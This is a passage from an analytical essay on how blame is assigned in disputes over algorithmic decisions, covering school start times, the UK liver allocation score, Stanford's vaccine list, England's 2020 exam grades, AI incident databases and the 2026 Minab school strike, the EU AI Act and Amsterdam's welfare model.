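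If the three groups cover everyone who answered, those averages imply that between 39% and 63% of respondents had their first choice. The figure is 39% if everyone else had their second choice, and 63% if everyone else had their third. Many families therefore still lost out, and those who lost most were unhappy. Some families may also have come to prefer the time they already had, which would make the schedule look more popular than it was at first.

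### Why the comparison proves little

Drossman and colleagues, who include one of the Boston designers, think the earlier plan failed because people felt excluded from the process. San Francisco's experience fits that explanation, but the cities differed in many other ways.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to change | The district could keep its old schedule | State law required later starts |
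| Families' routines | Schools were open as usual | Classes were online before the change |
| Time between announcement and start | About nine months | About four months |
| Evidence of families' views | Protests before the change | A survey after living with it |
| Approach to bus costs | Minimise them along with other aims | Keep them acceptable |

The law may be the main reason the response was calmer in San Francisco, which could not legally return to its old schedule. Boston's parents could hope to get their old times back by protesting. The pandemic had also already broken many of the routines that a new timetable would have disrupted. San Francisco gave families less notice than Boston did, so notice alone can't explain the difference.

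The evidence about families isn't comparable either. Boston's came from people angry enough to sign or speak out about a plan they had just seen, while San Francisco's came from a survey that left out high schools and was taken after people had lived with the new times for months. A survey in Boston might have found many supporters, and a count of complaints in San Francisco might have found many opponents.

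Even if the tool helped, the researchers had changed the objective as well as the interface. They no longer insisted on the best schedule, which left more room to avoid painful changes. The new objective might have prevented much of Boston's trouble even without a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet would probably have prevented little of it if every schedule in it moved young children by two hours.

### Letting the public use the tool

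A tool for officials shows them the trade-offs they are making, but a parent who receives the final timetable may still think an algorithm made the decision. Goodman suggests letting families test how a change for one school or neighbourhood would affect the others. A parent who asked for an 8:30 start could then see which other schools would have to move, or what the extra buses would cost. Some parents might accept their school's start time more easily. Others might be angrier, since putting a price on a child's sleep is close to the taboo trade-offs that Fiske and Tetlock described.

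Drossman and colleagues tested a version of the idea with chatbots. They used a simplified problem with ten San Francisco schools and three start times, which still allows 59,049 schedules. One language model played a parent, principal or official with hidden preferences, and another tried to find the schedule that person would like best. Across nearly 3,500 simulated conversations, the second model found the best schedule 65% of the time when the two could talk back and forth, compared with 17% after a single exchange in which the simulated person tried to explain everything.

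Boston's survey resembled the single exchange because families described their preferences before seeing any schedule. But the experiment used no real families, and each conversation served only one person. People in the Boston dispute wanted different schedules, so even if a chatbot found each parent's favourite, the district would still have to decide whose children started at 7:15.

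## Livers, vaccines and exam grades: disputes that mixed faults with value choices

Boston's start-time program did roughly what officials had asked of it, so the city had little to repair. In other disputes, the system contains real mistakes as well as choices that somebody was bound to resent. People have complained about both in the scheme that allocates donated livers in the United Kingdom. A Stanford hospital's list for the first COVID-19 vaccines and the grades England gave students who couldn't sit exams in 2020 also combined mistakes with contested choices. In those two cases, people in charge blamed the algorithm themselves.

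### How the liver score works

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, replaced regional lists with a National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) for livers from donors who had died of brain injuries. Whenever such a liver becomes available, most adults on the list get a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the score draws on 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood sodium, and six about the donor. The score is how much longer statistical models predict the patient would live with that liver than without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

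Both predictions cover only the next five years. If *T*(*t*) is the probability that a patient is alive on day *t* after receiving the liver, and *W*(*t*) is the probability without a transplant, then

TBS = the sum of *T*(*t*) − *W*(*t*) over the 1,826 days of those five years

The score is the number of extra days the patient can expect to live within that period. Someone who would die tomorrow without the liver but is certain to live five years with it would score nearly 1,826. The score would be zero for someone who would survive five years either way, even if the transplant added decades after that.

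The score doesn't determine who gets every liver. About half come from donors whose hearts have stopped, and these go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Of the other livers that reach the ordinary adult list, a random draw sends about one in ten to people with less common conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time rather than score.

### Three goals that pick different patients

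The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped consult patients about the scheme, explains that the health service considered three goals. It could give a liver to the sickest patient (need), to the one who would live longest after the transplant (utility) or to the one whose life the transplant would extend the most (benefit).

Suppose three patients could receive the same liver. The first would live two months without it and three years with it, the second three years without it and nearly five with it, and the third ten months without it and four and a half years with it. The first patient has the greatest need, because they would die soonest without the liver. The second would live longest with it (utility), and the third would gain the most time from it (benefit). Better predictions wouldn't settle which of these goals should decide who gets the liver, so the choice between them is a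 value conflict.

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group in November 2013 to compare ways of offering livers. It asked the group to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later the group recommended allocating livers by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in simulations, this system reduced deaths on the list and maximised the total years that patients lived. The simulations are good evidence about how to reach the two aims, but NHS Blood and Transplant had set those aims in its instructions to the group.

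Other aims were harder to put into a formula. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients thought it particularly unfair to disadvantage the young, who are often born with liver disease, while older people more often develop it through choices such as drinking. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that automation favours goals that are easy to calculate. No committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, and any figure it chose would provoke fierce objections.

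### Why older patients score higher

Researchers combined the blood results and ages of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh since 2002 with synthetic data to model the patients' scores. They compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49.

| Median | 60 or over | 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD, based on blood tests) | 56 | 56 |
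| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The older patients' median score was nearly twice that of the younger patients, although their disease was no more severe. Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to expect an offer. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not favour either age group.

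The gap could reflect a fault, a value choice or some of each. If older people do die sooner than younger people with equally severe disease, the predictions are correct, and any objection is to using them to set priority. If the models exaggerate the effect of age, they are faulty. The researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate, but they did not measure how much of the gap was due to error. An auditor could compare predicted and actual deaths by age, but this is difficult because the sickest patients often get a transplant and leave the list.

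The five-year limit contributes to the gap even if every prediction is correct. Narayanan and colleagues say the limit exists because the developers had plenty of data for five years but not for longer. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival within that period is around four and a half years for most groups. As a result, the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without the transplant. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, since the main argument for the new score was that it would account for survival after the transplant.

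Two hypothetical patients illustrate the limit's effect. Without a transplant, the older would live 0.7 years and the younger 2.4 years, close to the medians in the Edinburgh data. With a transplant, the older would live 12 years and the younger 35.

| Years counted | Older patient gains | Younger patient gains | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 2.6 | Older |
| 10 | 9.3 | 7.6 | Older |
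| 15 | 11.3 | 12.6 | Younger |
| Whole lifetime | 11.3 | 32.6 | Younger |

The five-year limit ignores the younger patient's last 30 years. Ignoring them is a value judgement, even though the developers adopted the limit because of their data. But doubling the limit to ten years wouldn't change the patients' order, because both would live through the extra five years and gain equally. The younger patient would move ahead only if the limit exceeded 13.7 years, and predictions that far ahead would be much less reliable.

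The older patient also has a strong claim. This patient will die within nine months without a transplant, while the younger one can wait more than two years for another liver. If another arrives in time, both will live. But if more urgent patients keep joining the list, the younger patient may stay behind them until too ill for surgery. So even if officials knew exactly how long everyone would live, they would have to choose between urgency and years of life gained.

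### Two faults in the liver scheme

The scheme also had faults that nobody would defend as a choice of values. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, criticised one of them. The score predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the developers had used separate models for the two groups, based on different data sources. Each model could look reasonable by itself, so the error appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

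For the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay cited a defence in *The Lancet* by Raj and others, who had pointed out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This might justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but not predicting that cancer would lengthen the same patient's life.

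NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* mentions another fault. In September 2019, an untested change was accidentally made to the liver scheme during an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes, and it changed the number of patients who appeared in the liver rankings.

| Problem | Kind | When it began | When officials corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested software change | Fault | 11 September 2019 | 19 September 2019 |
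| Cancer lengthened predicted survival | Fault | March 2018 | October 2022 |
| Five-year limit | Modelling decision that contains a value choice | March 2018, after a warning in 2015 | Still in use in 2025 |

Officials could remove the software change in eight days because nobody wanted it. The cancer fault took four and a half years to address, partly because it was harder to see, and in April 2025 patient charities were still asking whether the revision had worked. The five-year limit has lasted longest. To remove it, officials would need better data and would have to decide how much a younger patient's later years should count.

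### A warning in 2015 and a patient's discovery in 2023

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group used official channels to tell officials that counting only five years would underestimate the benefit to younger people. It also argued that waiting did more damage to younger people's careers and family lives. The group had described the problem with the objective accurately, and officials could still have changed it, but they ignored the complaint. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why. They note that a 2024 paper about the algorithm discusses the five-year limit without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

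The issue drew wider attention in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had learned by accident that a score would determine her place on the list. Her own liver doctors knew little about it. She could not appeal, and no doctor could override the score. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and colleagues, and saw how strongly the score depended on age.

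Trivedi told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority "no matter how ill". The Edinburgh figures suggest this is an exaggeration, because some younger patients with very severe disease could reach the necessary score. Younger patients could also receive livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which doctors allocate without the algorithm. But the people who blamed the algorithm were right that it put younger patients at a disadvantage. Blaming it was a reasonable way to find the human choice behind it, because their complaints drew attention to what it predicted.

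The complaints left out the people the scheme may have helped. During its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after transplants did not get clearly worse. The later record is less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic affected some of those years, and national lists replaced regional ones when the score was introduced, so the score's contribution is hard to determine.

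### What the liver review decided

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025 and asked patients which goals it should pursue. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission from seven patient organisations, asked the review committee to consider life gained beyond five years, reconsider the weight the score gave to age, and make the score reflect quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, described secretly planning suicide after two years on the list.

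PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors usually diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to a draft of the committee's report in September 2025. By its account, the committee recommended:

- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD;
- no use of age as an "unadjusted variable";
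- an appeals process and a calculator that would let people see their scores;
- extra points for patients whose diagnosis the main score does not serve well;
- clearer objectives for the scheme, and software that officials can change more quickly.

The committee went beyond correcting the predictions and proposed a different goal from the one the working group had chosen in 2014. The charities' request to count more years and the committee's move towards need could both help younger patients, but for nearly opposite reasons. Counting more years would favour them because they have more life ahead, while a score based on need would ignore those extra years and favour them because their disease is as severe as that of older patients who now rank above them. A 30-year-old whose disease was still fairly mild might do well if more years were counted and badly under a score based on need.

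The change may harm older patients. If the current predictions are right, older patients die sooner than younger patients with the same UKELD score, so giving both groups equal priority could mean more deaths among older people on the list. The change would also give up some of the benefit the 2014 working group hoped for. The committee may have good reasons to accept these losses, but a new score can't avoid all of them.

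In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about the cancer fault, so a published critic of the score now has a good deal of influence over its replacement. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the old score.

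PSC Support complained that officials had still not made some changes to the scheme that they had agreed to more than five years earlier. It asked for better computer systems, and wanted doctors to remain free, until the new scheme had proved fair, to allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. For the patients it represents, the delay in making agreed changes was a bigger obstacle than any confusion about what to blame.

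### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford's medical centre had to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. It chose only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who were treating many of the infected patients, but included some administrators and people working from home. At least 100 residents protested, and the leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms", as Joo recounts. Some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", and others carried signs reading "We don't trust them", which sounds more like a complaint about the leaders.

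The algorithm was a scoring formula that people had written by hand. *MIT Technology Review* published its rules that month. Employees received points in three categories:

1. **Age.** The score rose with age, and employees over 65 or under 25 received extra points.
2. **Job.** Employees received points according to how common COVID-19 was among people in the same job and department.
3. **Exposure.** Employees received points under California's guidelines on the risk of infection at work.

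Residents scored low on age because most were too old for the bonus given to young staff and decades too young for the one given to older staff. They also rotated between departments, so the formula had no fixed location for them and they missed out on points for where they worked. The missing locations were a fault by any reasonable standard, because the hospital wanted to account for where people worked and the formula failed to do so for a large group.

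Giving points for age was a value choice. COVID-19 was much more dangerous to older people, so a 64-year-old administrator had some claim to an early dose, but a 29-year-old resident was more likely to meet an infected patient. Correcting the residents' locations would have moved them up the list, but the hospital would still have had to decide how to weigh age against exposure.

It is unclear whether the points for infections in a job or department were a mistake or a choice. They were the same whether people had caught the virus from patients or at home. That made them a poor measure of danger at work, but they were more sensible if the hospital wanted to protect groups with many infections, whatever the cause.

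The leaders' explanation made a short list of rules sound impossible to understand. This doesn't seem to have slowed the correction, because the residents knew who had been treating patients and immediately saw that the result was absurd. The leaders promised to revise the plan and vaccinate the residents quickly. The protesters had advantages that most people affected by an algorithm lack. They worked in the same building as the people who had approved it, and the hospital could not run without them.

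### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, asked the exams regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that grades were distributed similarly to previous years. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told members of parliament that the regulator had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and that Williamson had decided on calculated grades without consulting it further.

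For A levels, the exams that decide most university places, the model worked in three steps:

1. Teachers predicted each student's grade in a subject and ranked all the students taking it at their school.
2. Ofqual took the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. This produced a set of grades for the school, which the students received in rank order.

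In larger groups, the teachers' predicted grades did not directly affect the result. If a school's record implied one A* in chemistry, the top-ranked student got it, and a second student of the same ability got an A. If its record implied a fail, the lowest-ranked student could fail even if the teachers thought everyone deserved to pass.

Ofqual used schools' past results because teachers' predictions were generous. In 2019 about a quarter of A-level grades were A or A*. Teachers' predictions would have raised that to about 38%, which would have been unfair to applicants from other years and to students whose teachers had been stricter. To keep grades steady, Ofqual had to lower many predictions, and without exams it couldn't tell which students would have fallen short of their predictions. Its model lowered about 39% of predicted grades. An outstanding student at a school with poor past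 results could lose a university place because of earlier students' results.

The model met its written objective of keeping grades close to earlier years, since the share of top grades rose only to about 28%. A model that matched earlier years perfectly would have drawn much the same complaint, so the main dispute was over the objective. But Ofqual also wanted to give individuals the grades they would probably have earned, and the model did this poorly. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, it gave the exact grade only about 60% of the time in a typical A-level subject. Even this test overstated the model's accuracy, because it ranked students by their real exam marks, which teachers in 2020 did not have.

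The treatment of small classes is harder to classify as a fault or a value choice. Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual used teachers' predictions for very small groups and gave them some weight in slightly larger ones. This was statistically sensible, but private schools have more small classes, so they kept more of their generous predictions. Their share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools. Nobody had set out to favour private schools, but officials could have noticed the effect before they released the grades.

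Students protested outside the Department for Education, and some chanted obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August, four days after the A-level results came out, the government and Ofqual gave way and agreed to give students their teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

Nine days later, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. "Mutant" implies an unplanned change, but the algorithm had worked much as the education secretary had instructed. For the lowered grades, at least, this is a very clear case of displaced blame. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had resigned the day before, and on the day of Johnson's remark the government announced that the education department's most senior civil servant would leave too. Williamson stayed in his job for another year. The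 remark may have helped him, but it can't have hidden his part completely, because many people were already blaming him by name.

Official reviews did not repeat Johnson's account. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the quality of government statistics, reported in March 2021 that it would have been hard to win public confidence in any model in those circumstances. It thought the teams had acted with integrity but criticised the limited outside scrutiny and the poor explanation of how uncertain individual grades were. Taylor had gone further in his evidence to parliament, saying that the basic mistake was to believe the public would ever accept such grades.

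The government had already abandoned its goal of keeping grades steady when Johnson made his excuse, so the excuse did not affect the main correction. That correction disadvantaged students whose teachers had predicted cautiously, because they now competed with students whose teachers had been generous. Universities also had to find room for thousands more applicants who had met their offers. The share of top grades rose again in 2021, when teachers assessed students without the model, and officials brought it back close to the 2019 level by 2023. Work that earned an A in 2021 could therefore earn a B in 2023.

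## Incident records and audits: whether misplaced blame enters the official signal

England's exam grades got a proper official review, and the reviewers did not repeat the prime minister's excuse. Most harms that involve AI never get such a review. Often the record is instead a database entry that an editor or a program assembled from news reports, many of them written within days of the event. If those reports blamed the wrong party, the entry can preserve the mistake even after the journalists have corrected it.

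### How a news report becomes a cause

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a news report. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one they already list. They then write a short description and name the alleged developer, deployer and victims. After that, a person or a program sorts the incident into categories. One set of categories comes from MIT researchers, who devised it to sort the risks described in research papers. It has a field for the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk", which can be AI, human or other.

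That field therefore records how a text describes a cause, which was sensible for research papers. But in an entry about a real event, many readers will take "AI" as a finding about what happened. Like Avery's distinction between the driver and the AI, a single answer also can't record that a person relied too much on a tool, or that a tool made a person's mistake worse.

Researchers and officials use these records to follow trends. Stanford's AI Index, a widely read annual report, used the database to report 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports.

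Little research has checked how reliable the coded causes are. In 2022, Pittaras and McGregor proposed a scheme for coding technical causes in which experts mark each cause as known or only potential, because news reports seldom contain enough detail to be sure. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the database, reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and concluded that some uncertainty was unavoidable. Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed 962 incidents in 2025. They accepted the criticism that a database built from news is of little use for learning about technical failures, and used the database to study how companies and the public respond to harm.

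None of the three compared coded causes with the findings of later investigations. Researchers could do this for self-driving car crashes, since American safety investigators publish detailed reports on some of them. Coders would classify each crash once from the first week's news and again from the official report, without knowing which crashes they had seen before. The share of coded causes that changed would show how reliable early entries are.

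### Two records of one strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in Crust News, a small outlet critical of the Trump administration. Other counts reach about 180.

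People soon suspected AI. American forces plan strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and uses Anthropic's model Claude to summarise documents. Claude was already in the news for its reported role in the capture of Venezuela's president and for a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Later, a headline on Truthdig's commentary *Release the Minab Report* raised the possibility that a different model, Grok, had helped kill the children.

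The strike appears in both public records. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists two news reports, and the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* lists six.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the entry | Editors wrote the description; a program chose the MIT categories | A program wrote the summary and explained the label |
| AI system named | Maven and Claude | Claude |
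| Cause | "AI", under "lack of capability or robustness" | A targeting error that Claude "reportedly" caused |
| Deaths | At least 150 | 165–180 in the summary, none in the explanation |
| Label | Incident | Hazard, meaning harm that could plausibly happen |

The editors of the AI Incident Database used "purportedly" and "reportedly" in their title and mentioned outdated target data in their description. The program's categories have no such qualifications, and anyone who downloads the data to count causes will probably use the categories. One of the two reports listed in the entry is a *Guardian* article that disputes blaming AI, under a headline that begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". The program's answer is therefore doubtful even as a description of how the sources presented the cause.

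The OECD page contradicts itself because the monitor seems to have treated several stories as one event, then drawn its summary and its label from different stories. The page lists six articles, nearly all of them Italian reports from mid-March about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Only one, an article about red lines for AI, led the monitor to find that an AI system had caused deaths. The summary at the top of the page repeats that article's claim. But the explanation of the label opens with the same two sentences that the monitor uses for an article about Anthropic's lawsuit. According to a disclaimer, the page does not represent the OECD's official views.

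This is displaced blame in an official-looking record, but there is no sign that anyone investigating the strike relied on either page. The more likely harm is to later research, which may count the strike as another case of an AI that wasn't capable enough.

### How the explanation changed

The first correction had come by 12 March, when Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and an American intelligence database still listed it as part of the compound.

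Six days later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They said analysts had probably put the Minab compound on a list of fixed targets long before the war, and human reviewers would have looked at it again a day or two before the strike. If the reviewers had noticed something odd, they could have requested a computer comparison of old and new images, but it was unclear whether anyone had. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

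That account went too far in clearing the machine of blame. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a July CNN report of a different failure. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-preparation software contained alerts about old intelligence. For the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but nobody had entered them in the database.

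AI became part of the explanation again in September, when Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, lists outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, although the article lists several causes, so a program that weighted headlines heavily would again identify AI as the cause.

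CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's summary of the American reports, describes how staff relied on Maven. Some at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Analysts had noticed the changes at the school in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, which hardly fits Albergotti's description of the changes as subtle.

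The July and September accounts are hard to reconcile. In the first, people paid too little attention to a machine's warnings, and in the second, they relied on a machine for warnings it didn't give. Both could be true if different staff used different programs, or if the alerts marked every old record and people had learned to ignore them. But the two problems need different remedies, because more alerts would help staff who wrongly thought Maven was checking the data and do little for staff who were already ignoring alerts.

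The amended test for telling a fault from a value conflict is useful here because Maven's written objective and its users' purpose seem to have differed. According to Palantir, Maven was meant to help plan strikes using the data it received. Central Command wanted to hit military sites and avoid schools, which required somebody to check the data. If the September account is right, the blame belongs largely to whoever let staff believe that the software was checking it. That could be Palantir, the Pentagon's Maven office or Central Command's own trainers. An investigator who had accepted in March that AI was irrelevant would have had no reason to ask which of them was responsible.

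Even so, the AI was hardly the main cause. People had left a school on a list of military sites for about ten years, and no report describes Claude choosing or approving the target. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran blamed people. According to Crust News, it found in September that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

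### Speed against checking

A limited value conflict lay behind the strike. Rechecking every target slows a military's strikes, and its commanders may think that speed protects their own forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

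Checking 340 targets against recent images in one eight-hour day would have taken roughly 43 analysts if each check took an hour, or 340 if each took the full day. Either number looks feasible because thousands of people already work on American target lists, although many of them would have been busy with other work. The military could also have checked only targets with old records, and started before the war. Postponing this one strike by a day would probably have had few drawbacks, since the target was a building and couldn't move.

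The Pentagon's own decisions had made checking harder. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that Pete Hegseth, soon after becoming Defense Secretary, drastically reduced an office Congress had created to help prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Shortly after the war began, he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" that he thought got in the way of winning.

People chose how much checking to do, and that choice traded civilians' safety against speed and staff. The strike on the school was still a fault, because it served no aim that anyone involved would defend. The choice and the fault are easy to confuse. Choosing speed made such errors more likely, but better records would have prevented this one at almost any speed.

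### An inquiry that stays unpublished

An official report could settle much of this. After a strike, the American military normally assesses damage in three phases. Hu (2026), in *美媒：伊朗小学遭袭事件调查被美军搁置*, relays CNN's report that officials finished the first two within a week of the strike but had not begun the third by early July. Analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carry out that phase almost immediately, reviewing all the relevant images and intelligence.

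One of CNN's sources thought senior officers feared annoying the White House. The agency had carried out such a review in 2025, after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and its findings undermined President Trump's description of their success. The agency's director later lost his job, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The same report describes a separate inquiry led by a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress said the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command held on to it.

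In May the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter requesting the complete investigation and a public version. In October Bloomberg reported that the report was nearly finished but that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay its release until after the 3 November elections. In a clip posted by Rupar (2026), a reporter asked Hegseth on 20 October what he had to say to the families. He replied that the investigation was continuing and "when it's time to release it, we will".

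The public version of the inquiry's findings therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Their accounts may be accurate, but the officials had interests to protect. "Overreliance on AI" is a fairly comfortable explanation for someone who had approved targets or cut staff, because it sounds like a technical problem. Palantir's reply serves the company's interests just as well.

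Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have already made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. Central Command also tightened its rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong entry can stay there until a person changes it.

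These changes address the September account better than the July one. They are an improvement because they give staff a check that some thought they already had, but they also give staff more reason to rely on Maven. The changes described don't restore the office that Hegseth had reduced. If people ignored warnings because they were in a hurry, they could ignore the new ones too. It would be useful to know how often staff have dismissed Maven's alerts since the changes, and how many of those targets turned out to be civilian.

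### What European law asks about cause

A legal duty to report incidents could produce better records than the news does. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly their developers, to report serious incidents. High-risk uses include hiring, welfare and some medical devices. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

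A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days after a death, when suspecting a link is enough, and two days for the most widespread incidents and for disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

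This is a better design than a single field for the main cause. Indirect harm counts, so a provider can't avoid reporting an incident just because a doctor or caseworker made the final decision. The words "incident or malfunctioning" also seem to cover a system that works as designed, such as a welfare model that discriminates unlawfully because a city chose the wrong target for it.

The provider still investigates its own product, and has an interest in finding that the deployer misused it. The legal test is whether the system led to the harm, and a report needn't explain who chose the objective or what alternatives they rejected. Providers needn't report a lawful trade-off that merely leaves many people worse off. The Minab strike would not have been reportable even if it had involved a European army, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

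The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but European lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, authorities will probably receive few reports under Article 73, and there is no record yet to show how well providers identify causes. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

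### Amsterdam's welfare model

Audits have an advantage over incident reports because an examiner can test a system before it harms anyone. Amsterdam unusually thoroughly tested Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and picked out those that caseworkers should investigate for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint account of the model in June 2025. The city wanted to investigate fewer people who had done nothing wrong and to treat different groups equally.

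Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as previous applications and assets. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. When they tested it on people whose investigations had found nothing, it still flagged those without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people.

To correct this, they reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. An invented example shows how the standard method works. Suppose that 1,000 past investigations included 400 foreign nationals, and found problems in 60% of their cases and 40% of Dutch people's. The overall rate is 48%. The weight for each kind of case is

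weight = share expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated / actual share

For foreign nationals with a problem, the expected share is 40% × 48% = 19.2%. The actual share is 24%, so each of those cases gets a weight of 0.8.

| | Cases | Problem found | Weight if found | Weight if not found | Weighted problem rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals | 400 | 240 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 48% |
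| Dutch nationals | 600 | 240 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 48% |

A model trained on the weighted cases no longer learns a link between nationality and problems. In Amsterdam's tests, this largely removed the disparity. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applications than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

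The bias may have moved because reweighting balances only past cases, and new applicants can differ from the people the city had already chosen to investigate. A short pilot also wrongly flags few people in each group, so chance could explain some of the change. The case looks a little like the imaginary care programme in which an overseer keeps moving places from one group of patients to another, but only partly, because a more accurate model could have reduced wrongful investigations for everybody.

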